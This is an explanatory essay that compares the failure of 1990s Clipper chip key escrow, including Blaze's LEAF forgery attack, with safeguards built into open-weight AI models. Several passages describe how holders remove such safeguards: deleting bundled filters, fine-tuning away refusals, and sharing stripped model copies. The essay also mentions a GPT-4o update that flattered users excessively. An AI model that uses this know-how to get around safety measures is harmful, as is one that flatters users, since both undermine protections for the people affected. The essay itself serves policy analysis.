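# Lessons from the failure of key escrow for mandated safeguards in open-weight models

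## What was key escrow, and what does it have in common with safeguards in open-weight models?

In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key, or the means to recover it, and can therefore read encrypted messages without the user's help. The US government began promoting the idea in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant telephone encryption chip with built-in escrow. Users could defeat the escrow mechanism, and by 1998 the government had abandoned the chip.

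Open-weight AI models have since raised a related problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Lawmakers, developers and researchers want certain safeguards, meaning measures that prevent, limit or reveal harmful use, to keep working after the developer no longer controls the models. In both cases, someone builds a rule into an object and then gives the object to the person the rule is meant to constrain. How well the lessons of key escrow apply to model safeguards depends on how far this similarity extends.

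### Encryption, session keys and escrow

Encryption makes text or speech unreadable using a mathematical procedure and a secret number called the key. Telephones and data links mostly use symmetric encryption, in which the same key scrambles and unscrambles the message. The two devices normally agree on a new key, called the session key, for each call or exchange, and anyone who has it can decrypt that conversation.

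Police who wiretap an encrypted call hear only noise if the cipher is sound and they don't have the key. To find the key, they would have to try the possibilities one after another. The Clipper chip used 80-bit session keys, so there were 2^80 possible keys, or about 10^24. The government's older standard cipher, DES, used 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so searching all of Clipper's would take about 17 million times as many trials.

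The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), which announced the chip, described encryption as a protection for business secrets and private calls that could also shield terrorists and drug dealers. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a National Research Council expert committee, officials chose to support strong encryption with escrow over two alternatives. Doing nothing would have let wiretaps lose their value, and supporting weak encryption would have left companies and citizens poorly protected.

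In ordinary escrow, someone deposits a deed or money with an independent party, who releases it once agreed conditions are met. In key escrow, the deposit was a key and the condition was legal authority for a wiretap. The manufacturer programmed a permanent secret key into each chip, and two government agencies each held one of the two components needed to reconstruct it. During a call, the chip transmitted an encrypted copy of the session key in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Investigators with a court order could obtain both components, combine them, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

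The National Research Council pointed out that every escrowed encryption scheme then on offer was meant to give very strong secrecy against outsiders and none against parties with authorised access, although people in the debate often confused escrowed encryption with weak encryption. Some users also choose escrow for themselves. Banks had long bought systems that let them recover their own encrypted files, and a company may want a spare key in case an employee loses one. Clipper's escrow feature, by contrast, served only investigators, and users could never obtain the escrowed keys, so the owner of a Clipper telephone had no reason of their own to keep the mechanism working.

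NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, made use of the devices voluntary in its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). But anyone who bought one had to accept the escrow.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model consists of a very large file of weights and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The expensive part is training, which adjusts the weights step by step over an enormous body of text. The finished file is ordinary data and costs almost nothing to copy.

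"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers who call a release open publish the weights but withhold the training data or the full code. An outsider then cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for questions of control, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify the model.

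The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to change its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Developers use the same technique before release to make a model follow instructions and refuse some of them. In a simple form of refusal training, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a polite refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to refuse similar requests. This changes the model's behaviour but does not necessarily delete what it learned earlier about the subjects of those requests.

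These models are no longer far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close enough to the American frontier to set off a public dispute about restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

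There are good reasons to publish weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote during that dispute that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Outside researchers can also study them in ways that closed models do not permit. But developers cannot recall weights once they have published them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, learned that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but existing copies would still work.

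### Why filters shipped with the weights do not bind a holder

The user of a closed model sends text to the developer's computers and receives text back. The developer controls everything in between, so it can screen requests and answers, keep records, check customers' identities and close accounts. These measures make up much of the protection around closed models, and refusal training is only one of several layers.

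With an open-weight model, all of this machinery is under the control of the holder, meaning anyone who has a copy of the weights and can modify it out of the developer's sight. A developer can still supply a filter with the download. This is typically a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's request or the main model's draft answer. If the filter flags either one, the surrounding software blocks the answer. But the weights produce the same draft with or without the filter, and a holder can remove it by deleting the line of code that calls it or by loading the weights into software that never had one. The removal cost, meaning the computing time, data and skill a holder needs to defeat a safeguard and the model quality lost in doing so, is close to zero here.

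Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable and therefore leave them out of their survey of technical safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight models. Developers may also be unable to monitor how a model is used, because it can run on the holder's own machine without any connection to them. Licence terms still apply but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

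Developers still have reason to include filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products on a model. These uses all depend on the model's holder being willing to leave the filter in place or not knowing how to remove it. A safeguard against a hostile holder has to be in the weights themselves, because they are the only component the holder cannot do without.

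A developer could hold something back by keeping part of the model on a server, locking the model to particular secure hardware, or distributing it in encrypted form. Casper and colleagues discuss all three options and observe that none is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user cannot run the full model independently. The options also face practical obstacles. For instance, computation on encrypted data currently works for models with tens of millions of weights, whereas leading models have many billions.

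Clipper put key escrow in hardware. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) explains that secure escrow had proved difficult to devise in software because software is easy to change. The mechanism therefore went into a chip that resisted inspection and alteration. The government also kept the cipher secret so that no one could manufacture a device with the same cipher and no escrow. A developer who publishes weights gives up both protections, because the weights run on general-purpose computers and every holder can inspect and edit all of them.

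Placing a safeguard in the weights is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. Three families of safeguard try to meet the requirement:

- Lasting refusals: training intended to make a model go on refusing harmful requests after a holder has fine-tuned it.
- Missing knowledge: either data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge or abilities.
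- Watermarks: hidden statistical or embedded signals by which others can recognise a model's output, or the model itself.

### The shared structure, and the difference in purpose

The maker of a Clipper chip and the developer of an open-weight model each have one chance to build in a safeguard. The manufacturer entered the chip's secret values once and could not change them afterwards, and the developer fixes the model's weights on the day of release. The owner then has the advantage, because they can experiment in private for as long as they like and lose little if an attempt fails, particularly if they have kept a spare copy. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the degree to which it keeps working after an owner has tried to remove it.

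In a 1995 presentation reprinted by the National Research Council, the FBI asked that escrow products resist any alteration that disabled or bypassed police access. It also asked that altering each product take significant effort, even after someone had altered an identical one. A sealed chip could conceivably meet the second demand, because each owner has to attack a separate piece of hardware. The demand has no obvious counterpart for model weights, because once one person removes a safeguard, they can post the altered file for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

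The two cases differ in purpose, however. Escrow gave a third party access to users' secrets, whereas refusals and missing knowledge withhold an ability from the user. The two therefore burden different people. Escrow put every user at some risk, including those whom no investigator would ever have reason to suspect, because a thief or a corrupt official might get at the stored keys. Model safeguards expose no one's secrets, but they hinder people with a legitimate use for the withheld ability, such as biologists whose laboratory protocols are useful for both harmless and harmful work.

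The difference also affects what a successful evader gains. Someone who got around escrow gained private communication, which Americans could lawfully have by other means, whereas someone who strips a safeguard from a capable model may gain help that is hard to find elsewhere. Escrow also required a device to provide access on every call, while a model can simply lack an ability. Someone who holds a model can switch off a mechanism but has to add any knowledge that the model doesn't contain. How completely developers can keep such knowledge out of a model is an empirical question, but the designers of escrow never had a comparable option.

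Watermarks do not fit this contrast well, because they withhold no ability from the user. A watermark is a signal that accompanies the user's output so that other people can learn something about that output. This makes the watermark more like the LEAF than like a refusal.

### Three kinds of holder

How well a safeguard works depends on whether anyone is trying to remove it, and who. With escrow, the National Research Council expected that many criminals would use whatever secure telephone was at hand and forget that the police could listen, while others would see a need for extra security and obtain devices without escrow. For models, it helps to distinguish three kinds of holder.

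The careless user does not try to remove safeguards. This user may be a wrongdoer who uses the model unmodified, or a well-meaning person who adapts it to an ordinary task. Özcan and colleagues note that even fine-tuning that looks harmless can weaken a model's safety training without anyone noticing.

The determined individual wants to remove the safeguard and has some technical skill, public tools, a modest budget and patience. Matt Blaze fits this description, though he was not a wrongdoer. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls how he found a way around the government's escrow mechanism as a young researcher at AT&T, using a sample card and its standard interface.

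A well-funded group or state can hire specialists, buy large amounts of computing power and assemble its own training data. NIST had this sort of opponent in mind when it estimated that the Clipper chip would withstand specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million for one to four years. The most capable opponents are governments that can train powerful models themselves. Whether anyone publishes weights is irrelevant to them, as Amodei argued in the Anthropic statement.

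The Clinton administration aimed escrow mainly at careless users. Its senior officials accepted that some criminals and terrorists would use strong encryption without escrow whatever the government did, and hoped to keep access to the communications of the rest. That goal made sense for wiretapping, because each call the government can decrypt is useful even if it can't decrypt others. It makes much less sense for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single determined person may be enough to do the harm. Careless users are also harder to separate from determined ones with models than they were with chips, because someone who could never remove a safeguard can still download a copy from which somebody else has removed it.

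## How did the Clipper chip enforce government access, and how could users evade it?

The LEAF that accompanied each Clipper call contained a 16-bit checksum to stop users from tampering with it. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge a LEAF that passed the checksum but was useless to investigators. On the equipment Blaze tested, a forgery took about 42 minutes on average. The user did not need to know the chip's secret cipher or keys.

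### The cipher and the keys

Clipper encrypted conversations with Skipjack, a classified cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and eavesdropping agency. Skipjack encrypted 64 bits of digitised speech at a time, in 32 rounds, under the 80-bit session key. Because the public could not inspect the cipher, the government invited five outside experts to review it. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. They calculated that, if the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, it would be 36 years before searching all Skipjack keys cost as little as searching all DES keys did in 1993.

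Investigators therefore needed the session key itself. AT&T's telephone security device, which contained a Clipper chip, negotiated this key by having the two ends exchange only public values and then each compute the same secret number. Someone who recorded the exchange could not feasibly work out that number, so the government relied on the copy of the key in the LEAF.

Two more 80-bit keys protected that copy. All chips that could communicate with one another had the same family key. Each chip also had its own unit key, which the two agencies held in escrow. The unit key was used only to encrypt session keys.

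*Key Escrowing Today* describes how officials generated and split unit keys in mid-1994. Dorothy Denning, who had reviewed the system as an outside expert, wrote it with Miles Smid, who managed the escrow programme at NIST. In a secure facility, a workstation generated each chip's unit key and a random first component of the same length. It then computed the second component as the exclusive-or of the two, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If the unit key began 1011 and the first component 0110, the second component began 1101. The exclusive-or of 0110 and 1101 is 1011, the start of the unit key, so the two components together were enough to recover it.

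Neither component alone reveals anything about the unit key, since any unit key is possible until the second component is known. Cutting the key in half would have been much weaker, because each agency would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

NIST stored one set of key components and the Treasury Department stored the other, both on floppy disks in double-locked safes. By March 1994 they held keys for 17,000 Clipper chips, and by June they had released none, according to the *Report of the NIST Workshop on Key Escrow Encryption* (Oldehoeft, 1994).

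### What the LEAF contained and how a wiretapper used it

At the start of a call, each chip generated a LEAF of 128 bits, made up of three fields:

- The session key, encrypted with the chip's unit key (80 bits).
- The chip's serial number (32 bits).
- A checksum that depended on the session key and the rest of the LEAF, among other things (16 bits).

The chip then encrypted all three together with the family key. The session key was therefore encrypted twice but the serial number only once, because investigators had to read the serial number to know which unit key to request.

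Denning and Smid set out what an investigator with a court order for a telephone line had to do next:

1. Run the intercepted call through a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board and a copy of the family key.
2. Use the family key to remove the outer layer of the LEAF and read the chip's serial number.
3. Send the serial number to both escrow agencies and certify that the wiretap was lawful. A government attorney had to confirm this.
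4. Wait for officers from each agency to bring their component on disk and load it into the processor, which combined the two into the unit key.
5. Decrypt the session key with the unit key, and the call with the session key.

Both directions of a call used the same session key, so the unit key from either telephone was enough to decrypt the whole call. With it, investigators could decrypt earlier recordings and follow new calls almost live until their legal authority expired. NSA and FBI officials visiting Bell Labs, AT&T's research division, explained that the escrow agencies did not examine the court order themselves. Blaze (1994) reported in *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA* that the agencies would supply any key an investigator requested on a certified form.

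### Why a chip would not decrypt without a valid LEAF

Government access required the LEAF to be transmitted, so a user who wanted to avoid wiretaps would try leaving it out. The sending chip could not prevent that by itself, because it relied on the surrounding equipment or software to transmit the LEAF.

The designers therefore made the receiving chip check the LEAF. To decrypt a message, a chip normally needs an initialisation vector, a 64-bit starting value that makes identical messages look different once encrypted. Chips in the Clipper family accepted this value only in a 192-bit package with the LEAF. If the LEAF failed the check, the chip did not decrypt the message. A user who dropped the LEAF could not communicate with anyone who had an ordinary device.

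But the receiving chip could verify only the LEAF's checksum. The chip had the family key, the session key and the initialisation vector, which were enough to remove the outer layer and test the checksum. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the inner layer to see whether it held the right session key. Storing every unit key in every chip would have solved this problem, but then anyone who broke open one chip could have decrypted everybody's calls.

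### How Blaze forged a LEAF

Blaze later recalled that after the Bell Labs meeting, the NSA invited him to its headquarters, gave him sample cards and agreed that he could publish the results. The card, then code-named Tessera, plugged into a laptop and was intended for encrypting e-mail and files. Its Capstone chip did everything a Clipper chip did and more. The card was also much easier to experiment with than a Clipper telephone, because a program on the user's own computer could pass data straight to the chip.

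Blaze (1994) found in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that the obvious ways to evade escrow failed. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session because the checksum depended on the current session key. It also rejected a LEAF paired with the wrong initialisation vector and one with a single changed bit. A user could not copy the checksum from a genuine LEAF into a false one, because encryption with the family key mixed the checksum into the entire block.

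The remaining option was to guess a LEAF that the recipient's card would accept. A user's own card could test a LEAF in the same way as the recipient's, so once the two sides had agreed on a session key, a program could submit random 128-bit strings to the local card until one passed. It would then send that string in place of the real LEAF. The recipient's device would decrypt the message normally, and the recipient would not have to cooperate or even know.

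An investigator who opened the false LEAF with the family key would find random bits where the serial number and the encrypted session key should be. There were about 4.3 billion possible serial numbers and only thousands of chips, so the number would almost certainly not match any chip. The investigator might well recognise the forgery, but the false LEAF would not help them read the message.

### How long the search took

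When a chip decrypts a random string with the family key, the result is also effectively random, including the 16 bits in the checksum field. These bits match the required checksum with a probability of 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536. Put another way, 2^112 of the 2^128 possible LEAFs pass for any given session key and initialisation vector. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries needed is 1/p, which here is 65,536. Each try took about 38 milliseconds on Blaze's equipment:

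65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes

Luck matters a good deal in such a search. Roughly one in twenty would last more than two hours.

The May 1994 draft of the paper gave 28 minutes instead. Blaze's colleague Steve Bellovin shows where that number came from in *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), a summary he posted with permission.

| Version | Average number of tries | Time per try | Average search |
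|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 1994 | 32,768 (2^15) | about 50 ms | 28 minutes |
| Paper, August 1994 | 65,536 (2^16) | about 38 ms | 42 minutes |

The published count is the correct one. Because the family key conceals the checksum, the user cannot step through its values in order, and every random string has the same 1 in 65,536 chance as the one before. The draft's count would be right for someone working through a list of 65,536 candidates with exactly one correct entry, which would turn up halfway through on average. The shorter time per try offset part of the increase from the draft's count to the published one. In *Final version of Clipper Protocol Failure paper* (1994), the message announcing the August text, Blaze said the new version corrected a few minor errors and asked people to cite it instead of the draft.

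The 42-minute figure was for a prototype card in an external reader, with software that Blaze had not tried to speed up. The search can also be split among several cards, and sixty of them would find a usable LEAF in under 45 seconds on average.

### What users could do with it

Blaze tried the method in a program for storing encrypted files. The search ran in the background and encryption took 30 to 50 minutes longer to finish, but the program otherwise worked just like the approved version. The search would also delay e-mail, which some users might accept.

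The search was less practical for telephone calls. The session key did not exist until the two telephones had negotiated it, so a caller could not run the search in advance, and few people would wait 42 minutes for a connection. Denning and Smid add that AT&T's device did not let its owner submit trial LEAFs, and that it timed out if a valid one did not arrive quickly.

Two people who both wanted to evade escrow could do so without forging a LEAF. Each could have their own card generate a LEAF for the shared session key and load it back into the same card, so that neither had to send one. The two cards would then have different initialisation vectors, but in one common mode of encryption this garbled only the first 64-bit block, and the sender could put a dummy block there. The two users could also encrypt the LEAF before sending it. NIST's standard prohibited this but could not stop them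 from writing their own software to do it.

Denning and Smid were less concerned about such pairs, who could have used another cipher instead. Blaze also considered forgery the greater threat, because a forger could communicate with every ordinary user of the system. Only one person had to be skilled enough to write the software, and Blaze expected that others could install it as a patch from the Internet with little or no expertise.

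The forgery was fixable, at some cost. Blaze considered several changes:

- Slowing each test to two seconds would raise the average search on one card to about 36 hours, but it would also delay every legitimate connection.
- Limiting the number of failed tests would stop the search, but someone could then disable another person's device by sending it noise. The NSA nevertheless planned a counter of this kind for the production cards, according to Denning and Smid.
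- Doubling the checksum to 32 bits would make the search last about five years at the prototype's speed. To make room, the LEAF could omit 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which investigators would then find by trial in a few seconds.

None of these changes would have stopped two cooperating users. A card could refuse LEAFs it had generated itself, but the receiving user could get around this with a second card. *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016), the National Academies' record of a workshop held that year, reports Blaze's view that the 1994 flaws were comparatively minor and patchable, but that the possibility of bypassing escrow was probably a fundamental problem with the design.

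### NIST's reply

NIST did not dispute the finding. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, released on 2 June 1994, said that government researchers had known and accepted that users could nullify the access feature, but only with "substantial time and trouble". It correctly pointed out that the method did not weaken users' privacy and that Blaze's own draft called it too slow for live calls.

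The statement also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose a simpler method. They could buy a product without escrow, or encrypt the conversation with a second device before it reached the Clipper chip. In the second case, the LEAF is genuine, so investigators can obtain the unit key, recover the session key and remove the Clipper encryption, but the conversation is still encrypted by the second device.

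A technical fact sheet from NIST (1994) explained why the checksum was so short. Industry representatives initially opposed any checksum, because on a noisy line a single error in the LEAF could block the connection. They eventually accepted one on condition that the LEAF did not exceed 128 bits. The session key took up 80 bits and the serial number 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The designers had first considered a 25-bit serial number, but they settled on 32 bits so that several manufacturers could each have their own range. *The Clipper Chip* (Denning, 1993), a technical summary from the week of the announcement, describes the LEAF without mentioning a checksum.

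NIST's defence is a good one for telephones, which were the first intended application. Blaze agreed that live calls were perhaps the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence. The defence is much weaker for the card, which the NSA was developing for e-mail and files. NIST wrote in its own fact sheet that 65,536 tries were "not a formidable task" and would take less than an hour. Once someone had written a program to make the tries, other users could run it with almost no effort. NIST replied that the production cards would have additional safeguards, which could have made forgery harder but would not have ruled out the simpler methods of evasion.

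The concession that simpler methods worked matters more. If a user could defeat a wiretap by encrypting twice, escrow could not bind a determined person even when every chip worked as designed. Officials had accepted this limit. According to Blaze's notes from the Bell Labs meeting, which mark the words as an approximate quotation, the FBI's representative expected escrow to catch "only the stupid criminals."

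NIST's argument about alternatives does not address a further reason the NSA had given for escrow at that meeting. The agency did not expect criminals to use escrowed encryption, but it wanted to avoid releasing a strong system that they could easily use against the government. A criminal who forges LEAFs undermines that aim in a way that one who buys another product does not, because the forger gets the government's own cipher and can communicate with everyone else who uses it, without the risk of a wiretap.

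### What the hardware protected

The tamper-resistant hardware protected its secrets from Blaze, who worked entirely through the card's standard interface and never opened a chip, extracted a key or broke Skipjack. NSA officials told the Bell Labs researchers that defeating the protection would take the resources of a national laboratory, and that anyone with that much money could design an equally strong cipher. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998) records that Skipjack remained classified until the government published it on 24 June 1998.

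Skipjack's strength did not depend on this secrecy. Brickell and colleagues considered the cipher secure even if an attacker knew exactly how it worked. The secrecy was meant to keep out devices without working escrow, but Blaze's forgery made a card supplied by the NSA work like one of those devices. The card's tamper resistance protected the cipher and keys inside the chip, but the user's software still controlled what went into the chip and what it sent to the other person.

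## Why did the US government give up key escrow?

The Clinton administration kept promoting key escrow in one form or another for about four years after Blaze's forgery, and gave it up mainly because the companies that made encryption products did not want to build it in. They argued that foreign customers would refuse a product whose keys American officials could obtain, and by late 1997 the administration had no convincing reply. Jarvis and Martin reached this conclusion in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* after interviewing eleven participants in 2021, although several of the eleven gave more weight to other causes.

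### From Clipper to key recovery

No law restricted encryption inside the United States, and the administration doubted that it could get one passed, but it did control exports. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 history, *Encryption Technology*, the government at first allowed general exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits. Such keys gave little protection. In January 1997, it took 3.5 hours to break one. Most companies did not want to make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export limit also weakened the encryption that Americans could buy.

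Clipper let companies export its 80-bit cipher as long as they accepted the escrow. The government also tried to create a market. AT&T had planned to sell its telephone security device with the older DES cipher and no escrow. According to Blaze, officials persuaded the company to switch to the Clipper chip and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new model. AT&T recalled the DES model. No other company ever released a full product based on the system.

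Industry objected above all to government agencies holding the keys. In July 1994 the administration agreed to work on a voluntary system for computer data in which private "trusted third parties" would hold the keys. Opponents called this "Clipper II". In 1996 officials replaced the term "key escrow" with "key recovery", which drew attention to the user's ability to get back a lost key. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed recovery as something everybody would want.

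Key recovery could be done in software, without a secret chip. In a typical design, the software encrypted each session key with the public key of a "recovery agent" and attached the result to the message. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. The agent could therefore recover the session key for the user or for the police.

Vice President Al Gore announced the terms on 1 October 1996. A company could export 56-bit products after a one-time review if it promised to build and market products with key recovery. It had to renew its licence every six months by showing progress, and this permission would end after two years. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. IEEE (1996), the engineers' professional body, reported that day that the key recovery agent could in some cases belong to the user's own organisation,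 and that domestic use of key recovery would remain voluntary.

Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance the same month, and it grew to more than fifty members. It is unclear how many of them meant to deliver key recovery. Jim Bidzos, whose encryption company RSADSI belonged to the alliance, attacked key recovery in the *New York Times* in September 1997. That month FBI director Louis Freeh told senators that manufacturers should have to build recovery into products sold in the United States. Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and not a change of policy. By March 1998 the Commerce Secretary was saying that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. The government then dismantled the policy in stages.

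| Date | Who would hold the keys | What companies could export without key recovery |
|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Two government agencies | 40-bit products, with a few exceptions |
| December 1996 | Private agents, or sometimes the user's own organisation | 56-bit products for two years, if the company committed to recovery |
| September 1998 (announced) | Private agents, for stronger products | 56-bit products, with no commitment |
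| January 2000 | Nobody had to | Retail products of any strength, to non-government users outside seven countries |

The 1996 concession had also lost much of its value by then. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000, and companies were asking to export 128-bit products.

### The risk of storing everyone's keys

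Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, Blaze among them, examined whether any recovery system could meet the government's requirements safely. They published their report in 1997 and revised it a year later. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, did not try to judge whether the benefits to the police outweighed the costs. They traced those costs to three demands that a business with its own spare keys would not make:

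- **Secrecy from the user.** A business recovers its own keys openly, and the owner of a key is the person most likely to notice misuse. The government wanted agents to release keys without the owner's knowledge, which removed this check.
- **Universal use.** Businesses want spare keys for stored files. They hardly ever need to recover the key to a telephone call, because the callers can simply start again with a new one. Investigators wanted recovery for calls, messages and files alike.
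- **Fast access.** Commerce Department rules required agents to answer a request within two hours, day or night. An agent could not keep keys in a bank's deposit box on those terms, and had little time to check a doubtful request.

To answer one request for a key, an escrow agent would have to verify the officer's identity, the court order, the target and the dates, recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might make such requests. Anyone who stole an officer's electronic signature key could also forge requests for other people's keys.

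The stored keys would make each escrow agent worth attacking. In the simplest designs, a thief who obtained an agent's private key could read everything that its customers had encrypted. Splitting keys between two agents, as Clipper did, reduces this risk, but Abelson and colleagues estimated that it at least doubles the agents' costs. The parts still have to be combined quickly somewhere, which creates another target.

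Key recovery also removes a protection called forward secrecy. Two telephones can agree on a key for one call and destroy it afterwards, so nobody can later decrypt a recording of the call, even by stealing the telephones. Key recovery requires someone to keep the means of decrypting the call and guard it for years.

Abelson and colleagues expected about 100 million Internet users by 2000 and hundreds of billions of session keys, and they knew of no secure system of comparable size and complexity. They also pointed out that the government's export specifications required products to let authorised people recover keys, which was the easier half of the problem, but gave no method for keeping everyone else out.

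The United States never built a recovery system on this scale, so the prediction remained untested. The study's influence on officials is uncertain. Jim Dempsey worked at the Center for Democracy and Technology, the industry-funded group that coordinated the study. He recalled that it "stopped the government from saying we know what we're doing. Trust us." Jarvis and Martin think that technical criticism had at most a minor effect, because officials could acknowledge a weakness and still consider it acceptable in exchange for access. But the study gave companies an independent technical argument for what they already wanted.

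### The price of a chip

In 2011, Blaze argued that escrow would probably have failed even if nobody could have forged a LEAF, because of the growing store of keys and the price of the hardware. By the 1990s, software could encrypt at almost no cost per copy, while AT&T's Clipper device sold for more than $1,000. At the National Academies workshop in 2016, Blaze added that the chip was difficult to build into other products.

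Clipper's price helps to explain why it found so few buyers outside the government. Price explains less about key recovery, which software could provide. The expense of key recovery fell instead on the recovery agents, who needed trusted staff around the clock and secure storage for years. Abelson and colleagues doubted that agents could stay in business, since so few customers wanted the service.

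Officials worried less about free encryption software than about the encryption that large companies would put into ordinary products, so they depended on those companies' cooperation. The best-known free program, Philip Zimmermann's PGP, soon spread abroad despite the export rules, but several of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed remembered it as too difficult for ordinary users. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. It would happily have left them alone in return for a guarantee that no company making more than $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program.

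### Foreign products and foreign governments

In June 1993 the main software trade association counted 143 encryption products from foreign suppliers and 133 from American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, which American companies generally could not export. Later surveys found 656 foreign products in 1997 and more than 800 in 1999, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Different organisations made these counts, so they do not measure growth precisely.

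The number of products also did not show how many people used them. The administration replied that few did, and that some of the products were weaker than their makers claimed. It also argued that a drug cartel with its own encryption would still have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems might have key recovery. This was a fair point about policing, but it did not answer the companies' commercial complaint. A German bank choosing between two equally good products had no reason to buy the one that let American investigators read its data.

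Export rules were also becoming easier to get around. In March 1998 the American company Network Associates, which owned the encryption program PGP, announced that a Swiss company had written its own version. The Swiss company worked from a published book, which anyone could lawfully export, and a Dutch company sold the result under the PGP name. That year a committee advising the President on exports found that American companies were encouraging foreign partners to add encryption to American software.

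It is hard to say how much business the companies would have lost because of escrow. The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that existing policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, but this was a forecast and included indirect effects throughout the economy. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at the companies' claim. He thought the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been escrowed there, under the control of Turkish courts. But nobody in industry wanted to try this, and nobody would have trusted the NSA's opinion of the market.

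Baker's solution needed other governments to run their own escrow systems, and in 1997 that became unlikely. The administration had sought support from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland were opposed. The OECD's guidelines said only that national policies "may allow" lawful access to keys or decrypted data. Marc Rotenberg, who led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, regards this as an explicit rejection of the American proposal. The Congressional Research Service read the guidelines as neither endorsing nor rejecting access, which fits the wording better. Even so, the administration needed a common system, so guidelines that left the choice to each country were of little use to it.

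The European Commission was more openly hostile, warning in October 1997 that people who feared monitoring through key access might stay offline, which would hold back electronic commerce. Over the next few years Canada, Finland, Germany, France and Taiwan announced plans to relax or drop their own key recovery rules.

### The courts and Congress

Three Americans challenged the export rules in court. They did not challenge escrow itself, but export permission was the main thing the government could offer in return for key recovery, so it would have had little left to bargain with if the courts had struck down the rules.

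Daniel Bernstein had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. Hash functions are used to check that data has not changed, and the rules allowed people to export them but not ciphers. Bernstein sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code, the text of a program, is speech under the Constitution, and in December that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained that speech. The administration had meanwhile moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's. In August 1997 Patel found the new rules unconstitutional too.

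Phil Karn wanted to export a disk containing source code that Bruce Schneier had already published in a book. The State Department allowed the book to leave the country but not the disk. Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's case in March 1996, calling the matter a political question.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to teach encryption to classes that included foreign students. Jarvis and Martin report that one judge sided with Junger in late 1996, but in July 1998 another judge, James Gwin, rejected the argument that the export restrictions violated free speech. The government won some rulings and lost others, all in lower courts.

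The lawsuits probably did not defeat key recovery, but they may have hastened the later relaxation of export limits. McConnell could not remember any policy paper that treated the lawsuits as important to the decision on escrow. Schneier thought they had no direct effect, and Dorothy Denning, who had advised the FBI, did not consider them a big factor. Jarvis and Martin agree, but their account of the lawsuits stops in late 1997, which they treat as the end of escrow. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in Bernstein's favour, and four months later the administration announced that it would lift most of the remaining export limits.

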